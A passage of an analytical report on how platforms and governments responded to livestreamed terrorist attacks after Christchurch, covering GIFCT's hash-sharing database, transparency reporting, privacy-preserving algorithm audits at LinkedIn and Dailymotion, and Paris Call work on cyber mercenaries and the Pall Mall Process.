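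GIFCT counts 35 activations from 2019 to the end of 2025, including Christchurch, which it lists as a "prototype" because the protocol did not yet exist. Only 13 of the 35 opened the database to an attacker's own material. Two of those 13 were in 2025, after stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow.

GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* records another 28 activations between January and 10 November 2026, almost as many as in the previous seven years together. Ten were Perpetrator Content Incidents. More attackers may be filming themselves, but GIFCT also expanded the framework in 2025 to cover more kinds of harm, so the two periods are not strictly comparable.

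### The Buffalo attack, May 2022

On 14 May 2022 an 18-year-old man shot ten people dead and wounded three at a supermarket in a mainly Black neighbourhood of Buffalo. He had copied large parts of the Christchurch gunman's manifesto and, like him, wore a helmet camera to stream the attack. By then the companies had had three years to prepare for a livestreamed attack like this.

In a diary he kept on the chat service Discord, the gunman wrote that he had considered Facebook but chose Twitch, partly because people could watch there without an account. About half an hour before the attack, he invited others to read the diary, and 15 people followed the link. Discord told Ofcom that nobody had reported his activity to it before the attack.

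Twitch cut off the live broadcast less than two minutes after the shooting began, a far better result than in Christchurch, where the broadcast had ended before anyone reported it. The Twitch stream ran for a little under 25 minutes, with the violence only at the end, and no more than 28 people watched any of it.

Twitch's speed did not stop the video from spreading. Ofcom thought one of the viewers had probably recorded it, though this remains unproven, and Twitch said nobody had used its tools to make the copy. The footage soon appeared on platforms including Twitter, TikTok, Telegram, BitChute and the video host Streamable, and millions of people saw it. Some people sent it with hateful messages to survivors of the Christchurch attack.

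GIFCT activated its protocol at 4:52 p.m., about two hours after the attack, and ended it at 6:31 p.m. the next day. In that time its members added about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos to the database. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022) took the number of variants as evidence that people were deliberately altering the material, but acknowledged that this number did not show how often the material had been viewed or shared.

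The main weakness was that GIFCT's database could match images and videos but not links. Facebook told Ofcom that its users had mostly shared links to the video on other sites rather than the video itself. Many of the smaller sites that hosted the footage were not GIFCT members and had no access to the hashes, so a copy could stay online at a small site while people shared links to it on a large one. By 19 May, Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that alerts platforms to terrorist material, had identified 105 copies of the video and the manifesto on 26 platforms.

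GIFCT had announced in 2021 that it would add web addresses and PDF manifestos to the database, but neither was in place when the attack happened. It hoped to finish the work that summer. Its breakdown of the database at the end of 2025 includes PDFs but not web addresses, and GIFCT planned for a group of members to explore in 2026 how to share them.

Ofcom published its review in October 2022 after more than 20 meetings with companies, researchers and officials. It concluded that the Call, GIFCT and similar initiatives had noticeably reduced the spread of footage from livestreamed attacks since Christchurch, especially through their crisis protocols. But it found that too few services took part. A platform that banned only groups on official terrorist lists would have had no reason to remove the Buffalo video, because the gunman belonged to no listed group.

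Ofcom praised the protocols, but its review also gives a reason to doubt how much they limit the spread of footage. In September 2022 a man killed four people in a series of shootings in Memphis, Tennessee, and streamed part of it on Facebook Live. GIFCT activated the same protocol as in Buffalo, but the Memphis footage spread much less. Ofcom suggested that the Buffalo video had a small group of committed followers to promote it, while the Memphis shootings did not appear to have an ideological motive. It wrote that the industry's response seemed to have "played very little role in determining spread". Two attacks are too few to show that the protocol had no effect, since the Buffalo video might have spread further without it. But the comparison shows that the number of copies that circulate after an attack is poor evidence of how well the companies performed.

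A separate review by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, looked mainly at what happened before the attack. James concluded that racist and violent material on 4chan, Reddit and other sites had radicalised the gunman, according to Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022). She also said that livestreaming services such as Twitch had been "weaponized" to encourage further attacks. Experts who spoke to Michigan Public (2022) warned officials not to focus only on the internet. GIFCT's tools do little about this kind of radicalisation, because they are mostly used after somebody has produced terrorist material and a company has found it.

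### Douek's "content cartels"

Douek calls arrangements in which platforms jointly remove content or users without adequate oversight "content cartels". GIFCT's database is one of the main examples. Companies modelled it on databases of child sexual abuse images, which platforms have matched against uploads since Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed the technique in 2009. That system works reasonably well because almost everyone agrees on what such images are and that nobody should share them. There is no such agreement about terrorist content, which journalists, researchers and opponents of extremism may have good reasons to post.

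In 2016 some executives at first resisted a shared database because legitimate speech might end up in it, and one predicted that governments "would all come knocking". They changed their minds by the end of that year, after attacks in Paris and Brussels had led European lawmakers to threaten legislation.

Douek's main worry, which builds on Llansó's point about mistaken entries, is that one company's error can lead many others to remove the same lawful post. Nobody outside the membership can see what the database contains or who added an entry, and when Douek wrote, there was no independent body to audit it. Ofcom, which is more favourable to GIFCT, agrees that sharing a database magnifies mistakes.

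Mistakes in identifying terrorist content are common. YouTube deleted more than 100,000 videos from the Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence of abuses in Syria. In April 2019 a French police unit asked the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 addresses as terrorist propaganda, including a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. Douek uses both cases to show how easily such errors occur. Neither case shows that GIFCT's database has spread an error, but outsiders could hardly find out if it had, because the database is closed.

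Cooperation can also make companies look more accountable than they are. After Christchurch, GIFCT's members announced that they had added more than 800 new hashes. Nobody outside GIFCT could tell what share of the circulating versions of the video these hashes covered, or whether some came from legitimate news reports.

Douek wants outside oversight of how companies use shared tools, but does not argue that they should stop cooperating. Shared tools protected lawful speech in the case of JustPaste.it, a file-sharing site that one young man in Poland ran alone. The site became popular with supporters of Islamic State. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic and might have had to ban the language altogether. Joining GIFCT gave him a way to find the propaganda and leave other Arabic posts alone.

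GIFCT replies that it does not decide collectively what to remove. Each company reviews its own matches under its own rules, so a mistaken hash should lead to a review rather than automatic deletion. The taxonomy covers only severe material on which members broadly agree. Members can comment on one another's hashes or withdraw their own. GIFCT has published transparency reports since 2019 and has commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR.

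Human review is the strongest of these safeguards, if companies carry it out. But they do not have to show outsiders how often they overrule a match, and a busy moderator may defer to a label from a larger company.

The feedback system is weaker. At the end of 2025, only about 2 percent of hashes had any feedback, and the vast majority of it agreed with the label. Members choose which hashes to comment on, so this rate of agreement cannot be applied to the other 98 percent. Some entries may also be impossible to check, because companies delete the original content once their retention periods expire and nobody can reconstruct an image from its hash. GIFCT says members may withdraw a hash when the original is deleted, but it does not require them to.

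An independent auditor could settle much of the argument by checking a random sample of recent entries against the original content and publishing the error rate. Only GIFCT and members that have completed an information-sharing agreement can now access the database. BSR recommended that GIFCT consider including people from outside the industry in its decisions. GIFCT has since enlarged its board, but the new board members are also companies.

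### Help for smaller platforms

After the attacks in Halle and Buffalo, copies of the attackers' videos stayed online longest on sites outside the main industry schemes. Some of these sites lack the money and staff to moderate, while others do not want to, so the two groups need different treatment.

To join GIFCT, a company must publish rules against terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, issue regular transparency reports and make a public commitment to human rights. These conditions give users some protection, but they are demanding for a site with a handful of employees. Tech Against Terrorism used to coach applicants. In 2025 GIFCT took over the coaching with its own free advisory programme, which helps companies write policies and looks for extremist material on their services. Six platforms made a human rights commitment through the programme that year, and three published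 their first transparency report.

Tech Against Terrorism also helps sites that have not joined any initiative. It keeps a database of web addresses that lead to terrorist content and sends alerts to more than 100 platforms, which decide how to respond. Sites can act on these alerts without matching software. The service also covers the links that GIFCT's database missed after the Buffalo shooting.

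Cost is another obstacle, since few small companies can afford to develop their own detection software. In 2019, Facebook released its matching technology for anyone to use. A 2025 partnership with ROOST, a non-profit that develops free, open-source safety tools, takes the same approach. Free software lowers the cost of finding extremist content, but a small site still needs people to review what the software finds.

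Shared databases and crisis response do not work on a site that refuses help. At the Call's 2022 summit, leaders promised to address the role of unmoderated and "alt-tech" services, which attract users whom larger platforms have banned, but a voluntary pledge gives them little leverage over a company that has not signed it.

Ofcom had more legal power over BitChute, a British-based video site that emphasises free expression, because it already regulated the site. After the Buffalo attack, it found that BitChute had a small moderation team with limited working hours, and that only registered users could report a video. BitChute then tripled the team, introduced round-the-clock moderation and let anyone report a video, according to Digital TV Europe's *Ofcom receives assurances from BitChute on protection measures* (2023).

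## Livestreaming, public reporting and recommendation algorithms

The Christchurch Call also asked each company to change how it ran its own services. Companies acted within days on livestreaming and gradually on public reporting. They had little to show outsiders on recommendation algorithms until 2023.

### The nine steps

Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter published their nine-point plan on the day of the summit. Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content* (2019) gives the full text. Each company promised five things on its own account:

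- to prohibit the distribution of terrorist and violent extremist content in its terms of use;
- to give users a clear and easy way to report such content;
- to keep investing in technology that detects and removes it;
- to identify "appropriate checks on livestreaming";
- to publish regular transparency reports with an explainable method.

The companies also promised to work together to develop shared detection tools and data, create a crisis protocol, educate the public about extremist content, and "attack the root causes of extremism and hate online", for example by supporting research and non-governmental organisations.

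The plan commits companies to less than the Call does in two areas. The Call requires "immediate, effective measures" against the risk from livestreaming, but under the plan companies only commit to identify checks that each can adapt to its own service, such as scoring streamers or looking at an account's past activity. The plan also leaves out recommendation algorithms, which the companies had promised in the Call to review.

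The evidence of action is strongest for the crisis protocol and the shared tools, both of which existed by the end of 2019. On detection technology, Facebook put $7.5 million into research with three American universities on manipulated video. The steps on education and hate are worded so loosely that almost any grant or campaign would satisfy them.

Anyone can read a company's terms of use, but checking how they apply across its services is harder. In March 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, published answers it had obtained from several companies by legal notice. The answers showed that WhatsApp, owned by Facebook's parent company Meta, did not ban every organisation on Meta's list of dangerous organisations from its private messaging service. Meta could argue that the nine steps cover content sharing and not private messages, and the plan is unclear on this.

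### Facebook's rule on live video

Facebook announced its new rule late on Tuesday 14 May 2019, the day before the summit, according to *After New Zealand mosque attacks, Facebook changes its livestream policy* (Youn, 2019). Until then, the company removed posts that broke its rules and suspended repeat offenders, which also stopped them from broadcasting. It banned people for a single offence only in rare, extreme cases.

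*Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research* (Rosen, 2019) described the change as a "one strike" policy. Anyone who broke one of Facebook's most serious rules, including its rule on dangerous organisations, would lose access to Facebook Live for a set period, such as 30 days. Sharing a link to a terrorist group's statement without context would be enough to lose access. Facebook also planned to stop the same people from creating advertisements.

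Rosen presented the rule as a direct result of Facebook's review after the attack and did not mention the Call. But the timing suggests that the summit at least gave the company a deadline. Ardern called the rule "a tangible first step" in a statement that Rappler quotes.

The rule affects only people whom Facebook has already caught breaking its policies, so an attacker with a clean record can still broadcast. Rosen did not say whether the Christchurch gunman had broken any before. The Memphis gunman streamed on Facebook Live more than three years after the rule took effect. Rosen's post gave no estimate of how many accounts the rule would restrict, so an outsider could confirm that Facebook had changed its policy but not that the change had made livestreaming safer.

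Facebook has kept the rule. Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024) still lists suspension from Facebook Live as a possible penalty from the first strike. Meta counts strikes on both Facebook and Instagram but applies these restrictions only to Facebook accounts, so the rule does not cover live video on Instagram.

In the Australian answers, which cover April 2023 to February 2024, YouTube, Facebook Live and Instagram Live all reported measures to detect livestreamed terrorist material (eSafety, 2025). Messenger, WhatsApp and Telegram had no such measures. People watching Facebook or YouTube without logging in could not report a livestream. This is a significant gap because nobody reported the Christchurch broadcast until 12 minutes after it ended.

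### What transparency reports count

Most transparency reports on terrorist content feature two figures, the number of items the company removed and the share of those items it found before any user reported them. The second figure is often called the proactive rate.

A platform can have a high proactive rate and still leave many terrorist videos online, because the rate counts only videos that the platform removed. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 terrorist videos and finds 990 of them before a user complains. Its proactive rate is 99 percent, even if another 5,000 such videos stay online.

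The number of removals is just as hard to interpret. It may rise because extremists are posting more, because the software has improved or because the company is deleting more lawful posts by mistake. A company could estimate how much extremist content it misses by having reviewers check a random sample of what its users see. It could estimate how often it deletes posts by mistake by having a second team recheck a random sample of deletions. Figures on successful appeals show only some of these mistakes, because many users never appeal.

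More companies now publish reports on terrorist and violent extremist content than when the Call began. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has surveyed the world's 50 most popular content-sharing services since 2020. Only five published such reports that year, according to Scoop's *OECD Joins Christchurch Call To Action*. OECD's *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online* counted 11 a year later, and its fourth edition gives 15 for 2022 and 17 for 2023. Growth had therefore slowed even though only about a third of the services reported. The number of reporting services among those that extremists use most intensively fell from eight to six in 2023.

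These reports are hard to compare. The OECD's *Current approaches to terrorist and violent extremist content* found in 2020 that companies defined terrorism differently, measured different things and published on different timetables. It concluded that nobody could get a complete view of how well the industry's measures worked or how they affected human rights.

The OECD, which endorsed the Call in 2021, tried to solve this problem by creating a common reporting format. On 3 May 2022 it launched the Voluntary Transparency Reporting Framework, a web portal where companies submit standardised reports and the public can read them. The OECD had worked on it for two years with more than 100 specialists. Companies report by answering a questionnaire that covers 12 topics and that even small services should be able to complete.

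Companies don't have to use the format, and it has not made reporting consistent. In its survey of 2023, the year after the format was launched, the OECD still called for greater transparency and consistency. It has also become more sceptical of voluntary measures in general. Its *Online safety and well-being* argues that persistent problems, including terrorist content, have shown the limits of trusting platforms to keep the internet safe.

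Questions from eSafety, the Australian regulator, produced details that the public could not have learned from removal totals. On average, Reddit took 1.3 days to respond to user reports of terrorist and violent extremist material, and Meta's Threads took 2.5 days. Google used hash matching on YouTube to find only exact copies of known material, although tools for finding altered copies were available. eSafety called this "deeply concerning" and pointed to the 800 versions of the Christchurch video. YouTube may catch some edited copies by other means.

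### Three years of talks about algorithms

The Call's supporters held a virtual summit in May 2021 to mark its second anniversary. Newstalk ZB reported that they agreed to look for ways to study "algorithmic outcomes", meaning what recommendation systems show people and whether some platforms steer users towards radicalisation. The promise was modest, because the companies had already agreed in 2019 to review their algorithms.

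Outside researchers were meanwhile looking for at least one company to host a pilot study of recommendation systems and terrorist content. The fact-finding exercise had been proposed by a project of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes a year of discussions with several companies about hosting the pilot, often with governments as go-betweens.

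Several speakers at the September 2022 leaders' summit complained of a "lack of traction" on the algorithm commitments, according to InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call*. They said third parties still could not audit the systems because companies released too little data about how they worked.

*OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes complex negotiations among the Call's members over outside access. It lists privacy, security, and intellectual property or trade secrets as obstacles, and accepts all of them as legitimate concerns. A log of what people watch can reveal their politics, religion or health, and opening a system to outsiders may give attackers a way in.

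Of these reasons, trade secrecy protects the company more than its users. Henshaw-Plath, a developer of small-scale social media platforms, told RNZ (2022) that companies did not have to treat algorithms as trade secrets. He thought that only regulation would change how large platforms behaved, but that regulation would be easy to get wrong.

### The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes

New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft responded to these objections at the same summit by announcing the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. The initiative would pay for new technology to study how algorithms affect what people experience online, according to Hearn (2022), in *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes*. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops free software for analysing data without copying it, would build the tools.

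The idea came from work OpenMined was already doing with Twitter. OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics* describes how outside researchers in that project tried to reproduce Twitter's internal findings without direct access to its data.

Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. Facebook had committed 15 times as much to its research on manipulated video in 2019.

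### How researchers query data they cannot see

OpenMined's software, PySyft, reverses the usual arrangement in which a company hands data to a researcher. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, explain how it worked at Dailymotion, a French video platform:

1. The company loads the relevant data onto a secure server. The raw records never leave its control.
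2. It gives the researchers mock data with the same structure, so that they can write and test their code.
3. The researchers send the company their question and code, with an explanation of what the code does.
4. The company reviews the request. If it agrees, the code runs on the real data.
5. The researchers receive the answer and nothing else.

Earlier methods often required researchers to travel to a secure facility or accept legal liability for the data. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* points out that researchers using PySyft can work from anywhere and take on less legal risk because they never see a user's records.

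Hiding the records does not fully protect users, because the answers to researchers' questions can also reveal information about individuals. If a researcher asks how many people in a group saw a post, and then asks the same question about everyone in the group except one woman, the difference between the two answers shows whether she saw it.

A technique called differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces an answer, D and D′ any two datasets that differ only in one person's records, and S any set of possible answers. The procedure is differentially private if

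Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) protect people more. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so including one person's records can make any given result at most about 11 percent more likely. Nobody can then infer much about that person from the result.

The noise makes the answers less accurate. For a count in which each person appears at most once, a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is ten when ε is 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters in a count of a million but can make a count of 12 useless. Repeated queries reveal more, because someone could average out the noise. The data's owner therefore sets a total "privacy budget", and each query uses part of it.

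This method therefore suits questions about ordinary posts, which platforms have in the millions. It is less suited to terrorist content, which is rare on large platforms, especially when researchers want to know how such content reaches a small group of vulnerable users.

### The first phase at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

By the time the first phase ended on 11 November 2023, four researchers had queried data from Dailymotion and Microsoft's LinkedIn. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

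LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows of data. Each row recorded the post that LinkedIn's algorithm ranked first in a user's feed in one session, according to OpenDP, the project that supplied the software for adding noise. LinkedIn required the noise and set the privacy budget. The researchers asked whether some industries received more attention than others, and how the choice of algorithm affected the job advertisements people saw.

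Posts from technology, finance and law were two to three times as common as those industries' share of American employment would suggest, while posts from service and government work were under-represented. Wagh and colleagues treat this as evidence that their method can uncover "subtle algorithmic biases". But lawyers and programmers probably use LinkedIn more than cleaners do, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the algorithm.

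Dailymotion provided 10 million records of video recommendations. The researchers studied how three of its algorithms handled videos with different "suggestiveness" scores, an internal measure that combines signs of violence and sexual content. The main algorithm, which accounted for 77 percent of traffic, recommended videos with scores across the whole range. The other two recommended only videos with scores below 0.5, perhaps because Dailymotion wanted to protect advertisers or comply with regulations. Beers and Toner report that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

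The researchers also measured how evenly each algorithm spread its recommendations. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every item receives the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 if a single item receives them all.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share of recommendations going to the top 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 | 23% |
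| Dailymotion, main algorithm | 0.68 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, second algorithm | 0.44 | 48% |

Dailymotion's main algorithm clearly concentrated attention on fewer items than its second one did. The difference between LinkedIn's two algorithms is less certain, because it is only 0.03 and each figure has a margin of error of 0.02. Comparing the two companies is less reliable still, because LinkedIn's data contained only the top post from each session.

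The accounts differ on how Dailymotion protected its users' privacy. According to the case study on the British government's website, researchers queried the data with guarantees of differential privacy. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion staff instead approved each query by hand, but also describe the calculation of Dailymotion's Gini coefficient as differentially private.

The researchers could not see the real data, which caused practical problems. LinkedIn's mock data was smaller and tidier than the real data, which contained many extreme values. Code that worked on the mock data ran into unforeseen problems on the real data, and the researchers had to learn what the real data was like through repeated requests.

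### What the first phase could not show about radicalisation

None of the published questions concerned terrorist content or radicalisation. Dailymotion's suggestiveness score comes closest, but it doesn't measure either one. A calm recruitment speech might score lower than a horror film trailer.

The data would not have been enough to study radicalisation anyway. To find out whether an algorithm leads people towards extremism, researchers would need to follow what the same people saw over weeks or months, compare it with what they would have watched without the recommendations, and find out whether their beliefs or behaviour changed. A record of the top post in one LinkedIn session contains almost none of this information. People also move between platforms, as the Buffalo gunman did. The initiative's technical report recommended studying how content spreads between platforms and adding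 other sources of data on real-world effects, according to OpenMined.

The audits were also not fully independent. The researchers had to trust that each company had loaded complete and accurate data. Beers and Toner suggest that future versions of the software could stop companies from deleting logs or swapping algorithms before an audit. Four people wrote the technical report, and the 2025 paper lists all of them as OpenMined staff. They may have been independent of the platforms, but OpenMined had an interest in showing that its software worked.

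Missing data is more likely to make an audit understate a problem than overstate it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* found that auditors with incomplete data tended to underestimate disparities between groups. The paper did not examine the Christchurch initiative, but its finding is a reason to be cautious about Dailymotion's good result on suggestive videos.

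### Twitter's absence and the missing large platforms

Twitter helped to found the initiative but does not appear in its results. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, about a month after the announcement. Beers and Toner mention a collaboration with Twitter in the first phase, while the *OpenMined* case study includes only Dailymotion and LinkedIn. Neither source explains what happened to Twitter's part. The change of owner is the obvious explanation, but the timing alone does not prove it.

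The published accounts also don't explain why Meta, YouTube and TikTok were not in the first phase. The Call allowed companies to review their algorithms in private, so Facebook and YouTube could stay out of the initiative without breaking their promise. LinkedIn's participation was easier to arrange because its owner was paying for part of the work.

The case study argues that, because of the first phase, companies can no longer legitimately cite privacy, security or intellectual property as reasons to refuse outside scrutiny. The pilots support this only in part. Researchers got useful statistics from two companies without seeing anyone's records, but the case study says the software was not yet ready for use on private data without OpenMined's help.

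A company could still refuse any question it disliked, including one about terrorist content. Beers and Toner therefore want laws requiring companies to accept important research projects. In 2025 the initiative's participants hoped to turn the pilots into "a global research network for algorithmic transparency", according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025).

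## What companies and governments did under the Paris Call

Supporters of the Paris Call promised little more than a willingness to cooperate, so the best evidence of what followed is the work they did in its name. They ran working groups and workshops and wrote a lot of guidance. But some of this work had begun before the Call, and some would probably have happened without it.

The Paris Call website lists projects under each of the nine principles. One is a campaign in Ecuador that uses the cartoon characters Cyber and Alerto to teach children about online risks. Another is a cybersecurity group that the European Emergency Number Association created after the WannaCry attacks in 2017, a year before the Paris Call launched. Listing such work may help others find it, but does not show that the pledge caused it.

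A few projects were new. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank, planned a regular group on the "public core" of the internet. The group would try to agree on what counts as a violation of the principle, an important detail that the Call's text lacked.

### The working groups of 2021

In November 2020 the French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, announced six working groups, which were to present results at the Paris Peace Forum a year later. The Forum is an annual conference on global problems, and its organisers also act as the Call's secretariat. One group was to recruit more supporters, and three others worked on UN negotiations, measuring stability in cyberspace, and supply chains.

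The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, chaired the group on UN negotiations at the French foreign ministry's request. More than 80 governments, companies and civil society organisations took part. As the Tech Accord's *The Third Anniversary of the Paris Call* explains, the group studied how other UN bodies, including some on disarmament, involve outsiders. It made seven recommendations, including an open accreditation process and timely sharing of information. It argued that participation should be regular rather than depend on ad hoc invitations. The companies had an interest in this conclusion, as did the civil society groups that states had also kept out of the talks.

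The CyberPeace Institute, a civil society organisation, led the group on measurement with the Hague Centre and GEODE, a French research centre. Paris Call Working Group 5's *Building a Cyberstability Index* (2022) starts from an international commission's definition of stability in cyberspace and divides it into five parts:

- confidence that people can use cyberspace safely;
- the availability and integrity of products and services;
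- the availability and integrity of information;
- peaceful management of change;
- settlement of tensions without escalation.

Each part needed indicators, such as malware infection rates. The group did not want to create another "black-box" index whose results nobody could check, so it looked for public data but found very little. For example, to measure confidence, researchers would have to collect figures from scratch or rely on other indices they might be unable to verify. The group produced a method but no index, and left others to continue the work. A finished index could have shown whether cyberspace was becoming safer, but not whether a particular supporter had kept its promise.

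The Russian security company Kaspersky and Cigref, a French association, led the group on supply chains with GEODE's help. According to Kaspersky (2021), more than 30 members worked on it for six months. Kaspersky also reported that the group found existing initiatives badly fragmented, especially on global security standards, and drew up a matrix of what states, large software publishers and other companies should each do. The matrix was useful because the text of the Call does not divide the work between governments and companies.

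It is much harder to show that anyone used these reports. The supply chain group presented its work at the Internet Governance Forum's *Bringing practical tools to the global community to secure ICT supply chains* (2021), but that does not show that any manufacturer changed its products. Early in 2021 the German Marshall Fund had suggested that the group monitor how many supporters adopted its tools, and that the UN group set a target for meetings with negotiators. Measures like these would have made it fairly easy to tell whether the work was used.

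### Advice on protecting elections

Microsoft, the Canadian government and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American think tank programme, led the work against election interference. Throughout 2020 they held workshops with officials, technology companies and researchers, each on one aspect of the problem. The organisers collected effective practices from the participants, and Canada published summaries of them on a government website. The organisers also planned a longer compendium for early 2021.

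This work matched the principle unusually well. Supporters had said they would strengthen defences against foreign interference carried out through cyberattacks, and the workshops pooled knowledge of how to do this. The Call is also a plausible reason these three organisations worked together, since they presented the project as a contribution to that principle.

The advice could help an election agency that chose to follow it, but it required nothing of Microsoft or any government. It also covered only part of the danger, because the principle covers only foreign actors. The Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, another project on the Call's website, warns that domestic politicians and groups increasingly use the disinformation methods of foreign states.

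Microsoft also acted on its own in 2019, when it revealed that a group linked to Iran's government had targeted accounts associated with a US presidential campaign. A brief that the German Marshall Fund produced with Microsoft cites this as an example of how companies can draw attention to bad behaviour by states. The disclosure was consistent with the pledge, but it doesn't show that Microsoft acted because of the pledge, since it had reason to warn its customers anyway.

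### Product security and the 2023 Microsoft breach

The main company programmes on product security are older than the Paris Call. The Tech Accord dates from early 2018, as does the Charter of Trust, which the German engineering company Siemens initiated. By 2025 the Tech Accord had more than 155 member companies. Its four stated principles are strong defence, no offence, improved cybersecurity and partnerships with other groups (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2025).

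The Charter of Trust is smaller and more specific. When the Paris Call website described it, its members were 16 large companies that had agreed on 12 baseline security requirements for their supply chains. A large manufacturer can write such requirements into its contracts, so they may affect suppliers that have never heard of either pledge. The Charter's members say they have made "security by default" an essential product feature, but this is their own assessment.

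The Paris Call connected these companies with governments and gave them another place to promote their programmes, but it did not create those programmes. Its wording on product security is weaker than the Charter's 12 requirements.

Microsoft belonged to the Tech Accord and was one of the Paris Call's most prominent supporters, so its security is a fair test of what these promises meant in practice. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They used a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

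The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated the breach. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". The board also criticised the company for taking months to correct an inaccurate public explanation of the breach.

These findings show that a company could lead a campaign for safer cyberspace for years while neglecting basic precautions in one of its most important products. They do not prove that Microsoft broke the Paris Call, because the Call sets no security standard for companies to meet. The investigation also produced a clearer response than the pledge had. A month after the board's report, Microsoft announced that it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security.

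### Company principles on cyber mercenaries

Supporters went furthest on the principle against the spread of malicious tools. From 2022 they concentrated on "cyber mercenaries", companies that sell spyware and other tools for breaking into computers and phones. These companies exploit software flaws that the manufacturer often doesn't know about.

In March 2023 the Tech Accord published five principles for the technology industry. Companies should:

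- take steps to counter cyber mercenaries' use of their products to harm people;
- look for ways to counter the market itself;
- invest in making customers and the public aware of the threat;
- keep their products and services secure;
- develop processes for handling valid legal requests for information.

The principles apply to the companies whose products cyber mercenaries attack, not to the mercenaries. Most of these companies already wanted to stop other businesses from breaking into their products, so they gave up little by promising to do so.

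That year a Paris Call working group went further in its own "blueprint", which the Paris Peace Forum (2023) also submitted to UN talks on cybersecurity. The group included Microsoft, British and French representatives, the Tech Accord and several research institutes. The group called an unregulated market for these tools "antithetical to the principles of the Paris Call".

Most of the blueprint's 12 recommendations are for governments. It recommends that governments set clear rules for their own use of spyware, prevent exports to likely abusers, disclose more about what they buy and consider blacklisting companies that violate human rights. It also recommends that neither companies nor governments allow the sale of these tools to private buyers, and proposes restrictions on former intelligence and military staff who join spyware companies.

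These measures are much more concrete than the principle they are based on. But the working group said that taking part did not amount to formal endorsement, so even the participating governments had not adopted them. It also asked supporters to report their progress at the 2024 Forum, which would have added a check that the original Call lacked.

### The Pall Mall Process

In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to deal with the same market. Google, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies represented at the first conference in London. A voluntary code for governments followed in April 2025, and guidelines for the industry in November 2026.

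The documents differ on how much credit the Paris Call deserves for the Pall Mall Process. The UK government's *Joint communiqué of the United Kingdom and France* (2024) acknowledges "the work originated from the Paris Call", but says the two countries were also acting on a decision from their leaders' 2023 summit. The French Foreign Ministry's *Joint Communiqué of France and the United Kingdom on the Paris Conference* (2025) says the process "builds on the work started by the Paris Call". The Paris Peace Forum makes the strongest claim, writing in *The Pall Mall Process Enters a Decisive Phase* (2025) that the process emerged from the cyber mercenaries group and a session at the Forum's own conference.

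Neither the founding declaration, which the UK government published as *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), nor the code for governments mentions the Paris Call. Both rely on norms agreed at the UN.

The timing is another reason not to give the Call all the credit. The working group's November 2023 blueprint already welcomed a Franco-British plan for an international process, so the two governments had acted before the group published its recommendations. The United States had launched its own voluntary agreement on spyware earlier in 2023. According to CyberScoop, many of the governments that joined it later also supported the Pall Mall code. The Paris Call probably brought some of the right people together and helped France prepare its position, but governments had several other reasons to act.

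The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) contains 47 practices. Some are specific. For example, governments should license exports only to a named user for a defined lawful purpose, record how officials authorise the use of these tools, and have a judge or another independent authority review that use. But 17 of the 47 commit governments only to "exploring opportunities", including opportunities to exclude irresponsible suppliers from public contracts.

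The code does not penalise governments that ignore it. In *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, said that without an accountability mechanism the code was "a mere declaration of intent". She doubted that governments would accept one for tools they considered important to national security. But she credited the drafting process with leading governments to debate their use of these tools for the first time.

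Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, had a more basic objection. She argued that governments were treating the use of spyware as normal, and encouraging more of it, by setting out how to use it responsibly. Many activists want a moratorium on sales instead. Supporters of the code would answer that around 100 countries have already bought such tools, according to British intelligence, and that few are likely to give them up.

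*Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 governments endorsed the new industry guidelines on 11 November 2026. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, and 27 governments had signed the earlier code. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, but they need only "consider" remedies for victims.

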